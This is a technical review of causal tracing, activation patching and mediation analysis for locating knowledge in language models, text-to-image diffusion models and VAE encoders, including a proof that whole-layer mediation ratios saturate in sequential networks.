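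Unlike the neurons' effects, the heads' separate effects added up to nearly their joint effect, with a difference of 0.7 to 11.3 per cent depending on the model and dataset. Vig and colleagues take this as evidence that heads work mostly independently. But the total effect was only 0.25, and small effects compound very little. For example, ten heads that each raised the ratio by 2 per cent would have separate effects adding up to 0.20 and a joint effect of 0.22. The contrast between heads and neurons may therefore be partly due to the difference in the size of their effects. Vig and colleagues had also removed the prompts with a negative total effect and the quarter of the rest with the smallest effects. Without this filter, the average effect was 0.115.

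Patching attention weights changes which tokens a head attends to, but not what it passes on from them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) studied how language models use evidence in their prompts and patched the two separately. A higher match score means the patched output is closer to the intended one. For typical heads in three of four arrangements of the evidence, patching only what the head passed on scored 0.85 to 0.92, while patching only which tokens it attended to scored 0.12 to 0.35. In the fourth arrangement, the scores were 0.61 and 0.72 respectively. A test limited to attention weights, like the one on GPT-2, could therefore miss the more common kind of head, whose effect comes mainly through what it passes on.

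Vig and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on five other language models. The effects of heads were again concentrated in Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text word by word. In a large version of BERT, which fills in missing words, they seemed concentrated or spread out depending on how the researchers scored the possible continuations. None of the five models had GPT-2's pattern of neuron effects, which were strong in the embedding and then dropped rapidly.

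### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a language model stores facts. The method uses three runs:

- In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in".
- In the corrupted run, researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Eiffel Tower", so the model no longer has the information it needs.
- In the restored run, the noise stays, but researchers patch one component with its value from the clean run. Later components recalculate their values.

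Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after restoring one layer. Restoring the layer recovers 0.6 of the lost 0.8, or 75 per cent. This patching ratio starts from the corrupted run, so it measures what restoring the layer recovers, not what the model would lose without it. Like any test of sufficiency, it can miss layers that work only in combination.

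Restoring a late component can bring back the answer even when a much earlier one stores the fact, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. Meng and colleagues traced facts mainly to blocks of neurons in the middle layers of GPT models, and researchers who study image generators have compared their results with this finding.

### Visual attributes in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion generates images from written prompts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and an image network called a U-Net uses these vectors while it removes noise from the image. The U-Net shrinks its representation of the image and then enlarges it. Its cross-attention layers bring in information from the text, its self-attention layers exchange information between parts of the image, and its residual blocks process the image with convolutions.

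Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied causal tracing to the text encoder and the U-Net. They tested objects, style, colour and action. They also wrote prompts about viewpoint and the number of objects, but did not focus on them because the unaltered model often got those prompts wrong. To trace style, for example, they added noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh" in the prompt. They then restored one of 70 layers in the U-Net at every denoising step. In the text encoder, which has 12 blocks, they restored the state of one layer at one word.

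Their outcome was the CLIP-Score, which measures how well an image matches a caption. It comes from CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. They define a layer's effect as

effect = |score of the restored image − score of the corrupted image|

The absolute value is the same for harm and recovery of equal size. If the corrupted image scores 0.15, restored images that score 0.10 and 0.20 both give an effect of 0.05. In practice, Basu and colleagues compared the scores of the restored images directly, which avoids this problem. To set the threshold for calling a layer causal, they had people judge whether restored images matched their captions, using ten prompts per attribute.

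The layers that could restore an attribute were scattered through the U-Net, with more of them in the part that enlarges the representation. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colour or action, and a cross-attention layer in the middle restored only action. In the text encoder, the output of the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject was the one state that stood out for all four attributes.

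Basu and colleagues describe the U-Net layers as storing knowledge, but their result shows only that many layers carry enough information to restore an attribute. At every step, they copied the clean values from a run that was already generating an image in Van Gogh's style. A layer that merely passed the partly formed image along could therefore restore the style without storing it.

The single state in the text encoder offered a convenient place for an edit. The method, DIFF-QUICKFIX, changes one weight matrix W in that layer. To remove Van Gogh's style, let k be the vector that enters the matrix for "Van Gogh", and v the output that the original matrix W₀ gives for a neutral word such as "painting". The new matrix minimises

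‖Wk − v‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

summed over all pairs of words in the first term. The number λ controls how strongly the method penalises changes to the weights. For a single pair, the solution is

W = W₀ + (v − W₀k)kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

If k, the vector for "Van Gogh", has length 1 and λ is 0.1, the output for "Van Gogh" moves 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, of the way to the output for "painting". A vector at right angles to k gives the same output as before. The output for a vector whose dot product with k is 0.5 changes by half as much as the output for "Van Gogh", so the edit could also affect similar artists. Basu and colleagues report that removing Van Gogh's style did not harm Monet's.

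The calculation takes less than a second, which is about a thousand times faster than methods that retrain the U-Net, and it removed styles and objects about as well, as measured by CLIP-Score. The researchers also replaced an outdated fact. For prompts about the president of the United States, the match with a caption naming Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the match with one naming Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit failed in each of the other 11 self-attention layers of the text encoder.

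### Other image generators

A year later, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on more models and got different results:

| Model | Text encoder | Causal layers in the U-Net | Single state in the text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | One CLIP encoder | Spread over many layers | Yes |
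| SD-XL | Two CLIP-type encoders | About 5 per cent of layers | No |
| DeepFloyd | T5, a language model | No strong ones | No |

They conclude that the single state arises only when a model uses just one CLIP encoder. In SD-XL, the U-Net receives output from two encoders, which may be enough to explain the state's absence. If the noise affects both encoders, restoring a state in one still leaves the U-Net with corrupted output from the other. Restoring the corresponding states in both encoders at once would test this.

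DeepFloyd's T5 encoder also differs from CLIP in how information moves between words. In a CLIP text encoder, each word receives information only from the words before it, so the last word of "Vincent van Gogh" is the first that can represent the whole name. In T5, information flows in both directions, and the words after the name can also hold part of it. The location that stood out in Stable Diffusion therefore seems to depend on how its encoder processes text, so there is little reason to expect the same location in a model with a different encoder.

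Basu and colleagues then replaced causal tracing with LOCOGEN, which works in the opposite direction. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a neutral prompt, such as "a house in the style of a painting", while all other layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the Van Gogh style disappears, those layers were necessary for it. Basu and colleagues call this a direct effect, but by Pearl's definitions it is an indirect one, because only the tested layers' text input changes. Testing only neighbouring layers keeps the search small. SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers form 68 groups of three neighbours, compared with 54,740 possible groups of three.

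In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts. In SD-XL, style depended on three layers starting at layer 45, and objects depended on a group of layers starting at layer 15. People who compared 132 pairs of images agreed in 92.58 per cent of judgments that the change had altered the intended attribute.

The 2023 study had found that cross-attention layers were mostly not causal. Both results can be correct. If a style depends on the text input to two neighbouring layers, restoring only one of those layers in a corrupted run does not recover the style, but giving both a neutral prompt removes it.

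In DeepFloyd, the locations differed even between prompts. The identity of "the British Monarch" depended on layers starting at 6, and that of "the President of the United States" on layers starting at 12. OpenJourney, by contrast, had the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues suggest that a model's architecture affects the locations more than its training data does. However, OpenJourney is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, so it may have inherited the locations with the weights. Training the same architecture twice from different random starting points would separate the two explanations.

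### Words inside images

Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, 2025) looked for the layers that determine which word appears on a sign. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in that word. For each cross-attention layer, they saved the values it computed from one prompt's text and patched them in while the model generated an image from the other prompt. They then used text-recognition software to identify the word on the sign.

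Three of 70 layers stood out for written words in SD-XL, one of 22 in DeepFloyd and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. These layers contain between 0.21 and 0.61 per cent of each model's parameters. DeepFloyd therefore has a clear location for written words, although Basu and colleagues, using causal tracing, found no strong location in it for the attributes they tested. The two studies differ in both the factor they tried to locate and the intervention they used, so we can't tell which difference explains the contrasting results.

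Staniszewski and colleagues report how well the recognised letters match the old and new words, from which we can estimate how much of the effect passes through the patched layers. In DeepFloyd, the match with the new word rose from 0.244 to 0.475. (It starts above zero because different words share letters.) Without patching, the match with the old word was 0.554. If the model can write both words equally well, patching has produced (0.475 − 0.244)/(0.554 − 0.244), or 75 per cent, of the possible gain. The same calculation for all three models gives:

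| Model | Loss of the old word | Gain of the new word |
|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | 108% | 80% |
| DeepFloyd | 95% | 75% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 89% | 33% |

In all three models, the located layers are nearly necessary for producing the old word. But in Stable Diffusion 3, patching the layer mostly removes the old word without fully producing the new one. This model updates its representation of the text from layer to layer, and the other layers still use the old word, which may interfere. Describing the layer as the one responsible for written text would obscure this difference between Stable Diffusion 3 and the other two models.

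### Diffusion transformers

Many recent image generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar attention-based blocks. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied three of them, PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX, using prompts about artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. They first ranked the blocks by the size of the vector that the relevant words added to the image representation. This ranking is observational, since a large vector might have no effect on later blocks. They then tested the highest-ranked blocks by giving them a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert".

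In PixArt-α, changing the prompt for four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80 per cent of the artists. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. In FLUX, the same method removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities more effectively than animals. The number of blocks to change therefore depends on both the concept and the model.

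Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a search through all groups of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best group lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.0812, and the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.0700, or 86 per cent as much. The ranking was about 28 times faster than the search. The search treated the last and first blocks as neighbours but still covered only 28 of the 376,740 possible groups of six, so a much better group may exist.

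Two studies from 2026 suggest that quite different layers are influential in FLUX models. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) removed everything that block 18 of FLUX.1 adds to the image representation. The images no longer had the requested hair curl, facial expression or season, and later blocks did not restore these attributes. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) set the attention layers' text-related values to zero, three layers at a time, and measured the drop in CLIP-Score over 100 random captions. It found the first three layers most influential in FLUX, and layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

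The results don't necessarily conflict, because block 18 could rely on text information that the early layers supply. But the random-caption procedure identifies layers that help the model follow prompts in general. It doesn't measure which layers matter more for one artist's style than for other content, which a researcher needs to know to remove that style. The study used this procedure because the localisation step of Basu and colleagues assumes that every layer receives the same text vectors, which is not true of these models.

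Patching text vectors between layers can show when they have absorbed the content of an image. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) did this in FLUX.2 Klein 9B, a model that can work from a reference picture. When the vectors came from the eighth of the model's first type of block, the output contained both a parking garage and the traffic cone that the prompt added to it, but the garage disappeared when they came from later blocks. The evidence is a small set of example images that the researchers judged by eye.

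Tests that swap prompts can find only components that respond to the prompt. If a prompt asks for "a photo of a person", the model has to determine the person's apparent gender and age, starting from random noise. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated images from such vague prompts, labelled the images with a classifier, and trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the label. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes on self-attention layers generally did better than probes on cross-attention layers. To check that the layers also control these attributes, the researchers shifted the activations of two to four self-attention layers in the direction given by the probe.

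Bias here is the distance between the model's distribution of labels and a reference distribution, where 0 means no bias. Steering the selected layers lowered it from 0.564 to 0.087 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.133 for age and from 0.558 to 0.266 for race. So these layers can influence choices that the prompt leaves open, an effect that a search limited to cross-attention would have missed.

### Is the located component the best one to edit?

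Researchers often locate a component to change it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on language models, describes causal tracing as the step that selects which blocks of neurons to modify in editing methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. It also warns that language models often process information redundantly, so a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

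Redundancy matters because causal tracing finds components that are sufficient to restore an attribute, while an edit that erases the attribute has to change something necessary. If either of two layers can supply Van Gogh's style, tracing finds both, but editing only one leaves the style intact. If the style needs both layers, tracing one layer at a time finds neither, although editing either would remove it. Basu and colleagues acknowledge the first problem in their 2024 study, writing that an edit would have to change many U-Net layers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 because each can restore an object.

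The best evidence that localisation helps comes from their 2023 study, which tried the same edit in each of the text encoder's 12 self-attention layers and succeeded only in the one that tracing had identified. The 2024 study also found that editing the located cross-attention layers worked better than editing all of them. Zarei and colleagues compared retraining five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks with retraining the whole model to remove the styles of 30 artists. Retraining five blocks removed the styles about equally well, did less damage to other content, ran 15 to 20 per cent faster and used about 30 per cent less memory. However, changing fewer weights might limit the damage wherever they are. A comparison with five blocks that the method ranked low would show how much the location matters.

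In DeepFloyd, however, LOCOGEN found layers that controlled particular facts, but edits to those layers worked poorly. Basu and colleagues attribute this to their edit changing the response only to the last word of the subject, while T5 spreads the information over other words as well. If so, finding the right layers was not enough because the edit was unsuitable.

The results of Zaleska and colleagues are mixed too. Retraining only their selected layers lowered gender bias from 0.564 to 0.535, whereas an earlier retraining method reached 0.050. For race, the two methods reached 0.449 and 0.198, respectively. Retraining the selected layers did better on age (0.681 against 0.746) and harmed image quality less. The two methods use different training objectives, so the choice of layers may not explain these differences. Steering the selected layers worked much better than retraining them. But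 for gender and age, DIFFLENS, an existing steering method, achieved lower bias and better image quality. This does not support the claim that the new method debiases best.

A successful edit can affect more than its target. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues switched off the 50 or 100 neurons, out of 1,280, that responded most differently to prompts with and without an artist's style. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also made the images worse, probably because the same neurons carry other attributes. The larger edit would have scored better on a test that used only prompts about that artist.

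## Why the mediation ratio saturates in sequential encoders

In the encoders of *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, a change can reach the latent means only by passing through every layer. Each encoder is a chain of three fully connected layers, with 256, 128 and 64 units for the tables and 512, 256 and 128 for dSprites, and a final step calculates the ten latent means from the third layer. In a language model or an image generator, a change can usually bypass a frozen component, so the result of freezing it depends on what the model has learned.

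The study changed one group of input features at a time, such as the columns about a person's employment, and measured how far the vector of latent means μ moved. It then repeated the change with one layer frozen:

TE = ‖μ(perturbed input) − μ(clean input)‖

RE = ‖μ(perturbed input, layer frozen) − μ(clean input)‖

The mediation ratio was close to 1 for every feature group and layer, in every architecture and on every dataset. The five datasets have 19 feature groups in total, so three layers and 15 models per dataset give 855 ratios, none of which helps distinguish one layer from another. The study attributes these uniformly high ratios to the way the layers are connected, and we can prove that the connections alone are enough to produce them.

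### The proof for a chain of layers

We can write such an encoder as

h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁), h₃ = f₃(h₂), μ = g(h₃)

Suppose we run the perturbed input but hold h₂ at its clean value. The first layer still changes, but no later step uses it. The third layer receives the clean h₂, so it produces the clean h₃, and the last step then produces the clean μ. Therefore RE = 0 and

MR = (TE − 0)/TE = 1

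Freezing h₁ or h₃ has the same result. The argument depends only on the order of the steps, so it holds for trained and random weights, and for linear and non-linear layers. The only exception is a total effect of zero, which makes the ratio undefined (0/0).

The proof requires that we freeze every unit in the layer and that each later step is deterministic. The latent means contain no sampling noise, so the ratio should be exactly 1. Values slightly below 1 could come from a small constant in the denominator, which programmers often add to avoid dividing by zero.

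A ratio of 1 also does not indicate how much information the encoder passes on, because the ratio is 1 whether the total effect is 0.001 or 5. On Adult Income, the β-VAE's decoder gave almost the same output whatever the latent values were, yet its mediation ratios were as high as those of the other models.

Patching a whole layer has the same problem. If we run the clean input but set h₂ to its perturbed value, everything after h₂ takes its perturbed value too, so the patching ratio is also 1 for every layer.

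### Cut sets

The result extends to any network without loops. A cut set is a set of components such that every path from the input to the outcome passes through at least one of them. Freezing the whole set always gives a mediation ratio of 1.

The proof uses the components that can still affect the outcome by a path that avoids the cut set. The changed input is not one of them, because every path from it to the outcome passes through the cut set. Each of these components receives values only from frozen components, from others in this group, or from sources that are the same in both runs. If we calculate them in order, each therefore has the same value as in the clean run, and so does the outcome.

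A whole layer of a chain is a cut set. The ten latent dimensions of an ordinary VAE together form a cut set when the outcome is the decoded image, although a single dimension does not. In the GPT-2 experiments of Vig and colleagues, the embedding of the changed word was a cut set.

A set can also have a ratio of 1 without being a cut set. In the earlier example where the width of the heart is 20a + 0b, the input connects to the width through both neurons, but freezing a alone removes the whole effect. This result is informative because it depends on the weights. With weights of 10 and 10, the ratio would be 0.5. So researchers who find a ratio of 1 should first check whether the components they froze form a cut set.

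Researchers also have to be careful when they select units by their response. Suppose a change in the input affects only 30 of the 64 units in a layer. Freezing those 30 at their clean values restores the entire layer to its clean state, because the other 34 did not change. The ratio is then 1 even if the next layer uses only two of the 30.

### Two units that divide the work

A small network shows what a ratio for the whole layer conceals. It has one input x and one layer with two units:

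h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

output = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, which the study's encoders also use, replaces negative values with zero. When x rises from 0 to 1, both units go from 0 to 1 and the output goes from 0 to 2. Freezing the layer leaves no effect, while freezing either unit leaves an effect of 1. The layer's ratio is therefore 1, and each unit's ratio is 0.5.

Smaller changes in x give different results for the units:

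| Change in x | Total effect | Ratio for h₁ | Ratio for h₂ | Ratio for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The single-unit ratios show that h₂ contributes nothing until x passes 0.5, and then twice as much as h₁. The ratio for the layer is the same in all three cases.

### Why zero violations don't show that an encoder is linear

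*Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* cites a "nonlinear interaction strength" of 0 for every model and dataset as evidence that its encoders behave almost linearly. This score is the share of ratios outside the range from 0 to 1.

In a chain, however, every whole layer has a ratio of 1, which lies within the range, so the score is 0 no matter how non-linear the layers are. In the network with two units, for example, the output rises by 0.5 over the first half of the range of x and by 1.5 over the second half, but the nonlinear interaction strength is 0.

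The study also takes the score as confirmation that saturation is exact, but ratios of 0.2 or 0.9 would give a score of 0 as well. The formula counts only cases in which freezing a layer makes the effect larger. It can't detect a ratio above 1, because RE is the length of a vector, which can't be negative.

The study also has a test for linearity that doesn't depend on freezing. It changed each feature group by 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations, fitted a straight line to the size of the encoder's response, and found R² values above 0.96. (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.) But three points are too few to rule out a curve. If the response grew with the square of the change, giving responses of 0.25, 1 and 4, a straight line fitted to them would have an R² of 0.98. If it grew with the square root, R² would be 0.99. Both curves would pass the test, although doubling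 the change would multiply the response by 4 for the square and by 1.41 for the square root.

### A sum that always works out

The study's patching experiments have a related problem. They take a source input and a target input, run the target, and replace one layer's activations with those from the source. The compound effect of the layer is the resulting movement of the latent means. To separate a layer's own contribution from those of later layers, the study subtracts:

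direct(l) = compound(l) − compound(l + 1)

The study proves that, if the compound effect after the last layer is defined as 0, the direct contributions in a sequential encoder add up to the compound effect of the first layer. According to the study, the two should differ in a network with skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers, and the difference could be used to measure how strong those extra routes are.

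But the direct contributions add up to the first layer's compound effect for any numbers. Suppose the compound effects of three layers are 5, 2 and 9, which no chain could produce with whole-layer patching. The direct contributions are 5 − 2 = 3, 2 − 9 = −7 and 9 − 0 = 9, which add up to 5. The 2 and the 9 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The difference proposed in the study is therefore always 0, with or without skip connections.

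In a chain, we can also calculate each direct contribution in advance. Patching a whole layer turns every later value into the source's value, so the compound effect of every layer is the distance between the latent means of the two inputs. If this distance is 4, the calculation gives:

| Layer | Compound effect | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

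Someone who took these contributions literally would conclude that the third layer does all the work. An untrained encoder would give the same pattern.

The published profiles are nearly flat, and the study correctly attributes this to the chain. The exception is dSprites, where some architectures showed a slight rise from the first layer to the last. Non-linearity can't produce a difference between layers when the patch covers a whole layer, so the study's suggested explanation, that compressing 4,096 pixels makes each layer more non-linear, can't account for the rise. The experiment must have departed from exact whole-layer patching in some way, perhaps by using different pairs of images for each layer. Patching the same number of units in each layer would also produce a rise, because the layers become narrower, but then we would expect a rise on the tables as well.

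The compound effect equals the distance between two sets of latent means, so comparing it across models shows how widely each encoder spreads its inputs. If all ten means have a standard deviation of 1, the typical distance is √20, or about 4.5. If five of them collapse to a constant, it falls to √10, or about 3.2. A researcher could measure this spread by encoding the two inputs, without patching anything. The effect was lowest for the β-VAE and highest for the standard VAE and the DIP-VAE. The study treats this as independent confirmation of its CES ranking, but the two measures aren't fully independent, because the calibrated CES uses the spread of the same means to help set the width of its sweep.

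### Did convolution prevent saturation in the earlier study?

Convolutional encoders can saturate too, although *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* says the spatial structure of these encoders lets some information flow outside the sequence of layers, and that this is why the earlier work on images did not run into saturation. A convolution only restricts which values each unit receives. A unit in the second layer might use only a 4 by 4 patch of the first layer's maps, but all its input still comes from that layer. Roy and colleagues list their encoder as a chain of convolutional layers followed by a linear step that calculates the latent means, so freezing every channel of one layer at every position must give a ratio of 1.

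Convolution affects the result if we freeze part of a layer, but not if we freeze the whole layer. When a small heart moves, the first layer's values change only near its old and new positions. Freezing those two areas would therefore restore the whole layer, and freezing the rest of the map would have no effect. Researchers could use this to locate the information about a movement in the image.

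The published numbers nevertheless differ from 1, and they differ between versions. The table shows the strength of mediation for shape, first from the May 2025 version and then from the later one:

| Convolutional layer | Standard VAE, May 2025 | FactorVAE, May 2025 | β-VAE, May 2025 | β-VAE, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.423 | 0.512 | 0.357 | 0.139 |
| Second | 0.567 | 0.487 | 0.501 | 0.120 |
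| Third | 0.328 | 0.341 | 0.613 | 0.001 |

In May, Roy concluded that the β-VAE processes shape in stages and relies most on its third layer. In the later version, Roy and colleagues conclude that the first two layers encode most of the information and the third only refines it. But information can reach the latent means only through the third layer, so all of the effect of a change in shape must pass through that layer, not just 0.1 per cent of it.

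In the later paper's definition, all activations outside the patched component keep their original values. We can read this in two ways, and neither produces the reported pattern:

- If later layers recalculate their values, patching any whole layer produces the total effect. The three ratios are 1, 1 and 1.
- If later layers literally keep their original values, a change in the first or second layer goes no further. Only the third layer can affect the latent means, so the ratios are 0, 0 and 1.

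The reported 0.139, 0.120 and 0.001 even put the smallest value where the second reading puts the only non-zero one.

Perhaps the figures are averages over single channels. This could explain the first two, but probably not the third. The step from the third layer to the latent means is linear, so the separate effects of that layer's channels must add up, as vectors, to the total effect, and their lengths must add up to at least the length of the total. With the 128 channels in the May version, the average ratio can't be below 1/128, or about 0.008. An average that rounds to 0.001 would require more than 660 channels.

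The same reading creates a different problem for the May figures. The β-VAE's third layer had a value of 0.613, which could be an average over channels, since the three strongest channels had values of 0.783, 0.721 and 0.695. But if 128 channels averaged 0.613, their separate effects would add up to 78 times the total effect, and nearly all of this would have to cancel.

The May version also lists channels 4, 12 and 23 as the strongest mediators in the first layer of all three models. Comparing channels by number makes sense only if the models started from the same random weights. Otherwise, channel 4 in one model has no particular relation to channel 4 in another, just as the order of the latent dimensions is arbitrary.

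The later paper also lists "mediation" values from 191.51 to 588.28 for a standard VAE and a FactorVAE on each dataset. These are even further from a share of the total effect. Effects that cancel can push the ratio for a single unit well above 1, but the ratio for a whole layer can't exceed 1. The listed values may be sums over many channels, factors and latent dimensions, or effects that the code never divided by the total.

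Within each dataset, the two architectures' values differ by no more than 2 per cent. The values for CelebA are about 191 to 195, compared with 516 to 588 for the other datasets. Roy and colleagues attribute the low values to information about correlated attributes being more widely distributed. If the values are sums, CelebA's could also be lower because fewer terms were added.

The layer figures vary just as little. In each layer, the mediation strengths for shape, scale, orientation and the two positions differed by less than 0.01, and the standard VAE and the β-VAE had almost the same pattern. Roy and colleagues conclude that the convolutional layers extract features the same way for all factors, and that the encoder separates the factors only in its final linear step. That may be true, but the mediation strengths would also hardly vary between factors and models if they depended mainly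 on the network's wiring or on how the code averages.

The code in the paper's repository would have to show which activations the experiment replaced, whether later layers recalculated their values, and what the averages and sums include. Without those details, the pattern across layers and the values in the hundreds are unexplained and don't support the claim that convolution prevents saturation.

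Researchers can also use the proof to check their code before applying it to single units. In any chain, freezing a whole layer must give a mediation ratio of exactly 1, so a program that returns 0.139 either measures something else or contains an error.

### Do skip connections solve the problem?

As a remedy, *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* recommends encoders with skip connections, residual blocks or attention. A residual block calculates a value from its input and adds it to that input. Suppose a block receives x and adds 0.5x:

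output = x + 0.5x

When x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1.5. If we freeze the branch that calculates 0.5x, the output still rises by 1, so the ratio is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. But if we freeze the sum after the addition, the output doesn't change and the ratio is 1. The skip connection keeps the ratio below 1 only if we freeze the branch without freezing the value that goes around it.

With two such blocks in a row, the output is 1.5 × 1.5x = 2.25x, and we get:

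| Frozen component | Remaining effect | Mediation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First branch | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Second branch | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Both branches | 1 | 0.56 |
| Sum after the first block | 0 | 1 |
| Sum after the second block | 0 | 1 |

The mediation ratio saturates for the sum after each block, as it does for a whole layer of a chain, but the ratios for the branches depend on the weights. If the first branch learned to add 3x instead of 0.5x, its ratio would be 0.75. The two separate branch ratios in the table add up to 0.67, more than the 0.56 for both branches together, because each includes the path that passes through both.

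Attention creates routes between positions in a text, but some cut sets remain. Suppose two prompts differ in one word and the outcome is the model's prediction after the last word. In a model like GPT-2, patching the changed word's position before the first attention layer produces the whole effect. After the last layer, the model calculates its prediction from the last position alone, so patching that position also produces the whole effect. A chart of patching results by layer and position will therefore show full effects at these two places in any such model, while the results between them depend on what the model has learned.

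Training another VAE with skip connections also changes the object of study, so researchers learn little from it about how an existing sequential VAE works. For that purpose, freezing smaller parts of the existing encoder is more useful.

### Tests that can distinguish the parts

The simplest alternative is to freeze one unit at a time. The encoder for the tables has 256 + 128 + 64 = 448 units. With four feature groups, testing them all takes 1,792 frozen runs per row of data, plus one clean and four perturbed runs. This is feasible for such small networks. As in the two-unit example, the results can show which units contribute and how their contributions change with the input.

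Researchers can also treat each latent mean as a separate outcome instead of combining ten changes into one distance. This alone wouldn't prevent saturation, because freezing a whole layer restores every latent mean. Combined with single-unit freezing, however, it could show that one unit carries information about employment to the third latent dimension and another carries it to the seventh. Researchers can then freeze individual latent dimensions and measure the decoded columns, since no single dimension is a cut set for the decoder's output.

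A factor may also lie along a direction that combines several units. We freeze a direction or a larger subspace by removing the part of the layer's change that lies within it. In the example with two units, the layer moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) when x goes from 0 to 1. Freezing the direction (1, 1) removes the whole effect, while freezing (1, −1) removes none of it.

The mediation ratio saturates automatically for some subspaces. If we choose the direction from a layer's clean values to its perturbed values, freezing it for the same input restores the clean layer. Researchers therefore have to choose the direction using some inputs and test it on others. The ten latent means are weighted sums of the 64 units in the table encoder's last layer, so freezing the subspace that the ten sets of weights define fixes all the means, regardless of training. A test with ten or more dimensions in this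 layer can also reach a ratio of 1 without finding anything specific to the factor.

Path tests can show how units in successive layers work together. The study calls its subtraction of compound effects "path-specific activation patching", but it patches whole layers, and a chain of whole layers has only one path. Between single units, the table encoder has 256 × 128 × 64 paths, or about 2.1 million. Researchers could first freeze units one at a time to choose five in each layer, which would leave 125 paths to test.

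### Controls for size, selection and training

To compare layers, researchers can freeze progressively more units and record how quickly the ratio approaches 1. Suppose two layers have four units each and the outcome is a weighted sum of them. In layer A, the units contribute 70, 20, 5 and 5 per cent of the effect. In layer B, each contributes 25 per cent:

| Units frozen, strongest first | Ratio in layer A | Ratio in layer B |
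|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio ends at 1 for both layers, but layer A concentrates the effect in fewer units. If some contributions have opposite signs, the ratio can rise above 1 before falling back to it.

Larger sets tend to have higher ratios because they contain more of the layer, so researchers should compare a chosen set with random sets of the same size. For one latent mean and the last layer of the table encoder, the contributions of the 64 units add up to 1, so random sets of 16 have an average ratio of 16/64, or 0.25. For earlier layers, whose effects don't simply add, researchers would have to estimate this average by testing many random sets.

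However, random sets don't correct for the selection of the strongest units. Some units will contribute more than others even in an untrained network. If the contributions of 64 units were in the proportions 1, 2, 3, ..., 64, the strongest 16 would account for 43 per cent of the effect. To learn whether training has concentrated the effect, researchers should select the strongest 16 units in the same way in several untrained networks of the same design. They should also choose the units on one set of inputs and measure the ratio on another, so that chance differences between inputs don't inflate the result.

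The March 2026 study used a similar control for its modularity score, which is high when each latent dimension responds to only one feature group. The score averaged 0.099 with the real groups and 0.080 with groups of randomly assigned features, about 81 per cent as high. The same comparison for the whole-layer mediation ratio would have given 100 per cent, because the ratio is 1 for any group of features that has an effect.

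Even a test that avoids saturation needs an input change that represents the factor. The study raises every feature in a group by the same number of standard deviations. Many columns in Adult Income are indicators, such as one that is 1 for people in a given occupation and 0 for everyone else. If 10 per cent of people have that occupation, the column has a standard deviation of 0.3, so raising it by one standard deviation adds 0.3 to everyone's value. Doing this to all the occupation columns at once adds a fraction of every occupation to each person's record.

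On dSprites, the study assigns each pixel to the factor that affects it most, then raises every pixel in one group by one standard deviation. For a pixel that is white in 5 per cent of images, that is 0.22, so a black pixel becomes dark grey and a white one takes the impossible value of 1.22. This changes the brightness of part of the image without moving the shape. To test horizontal position, researchers could use two dSprites images that differ only in that factor and freeze single units.
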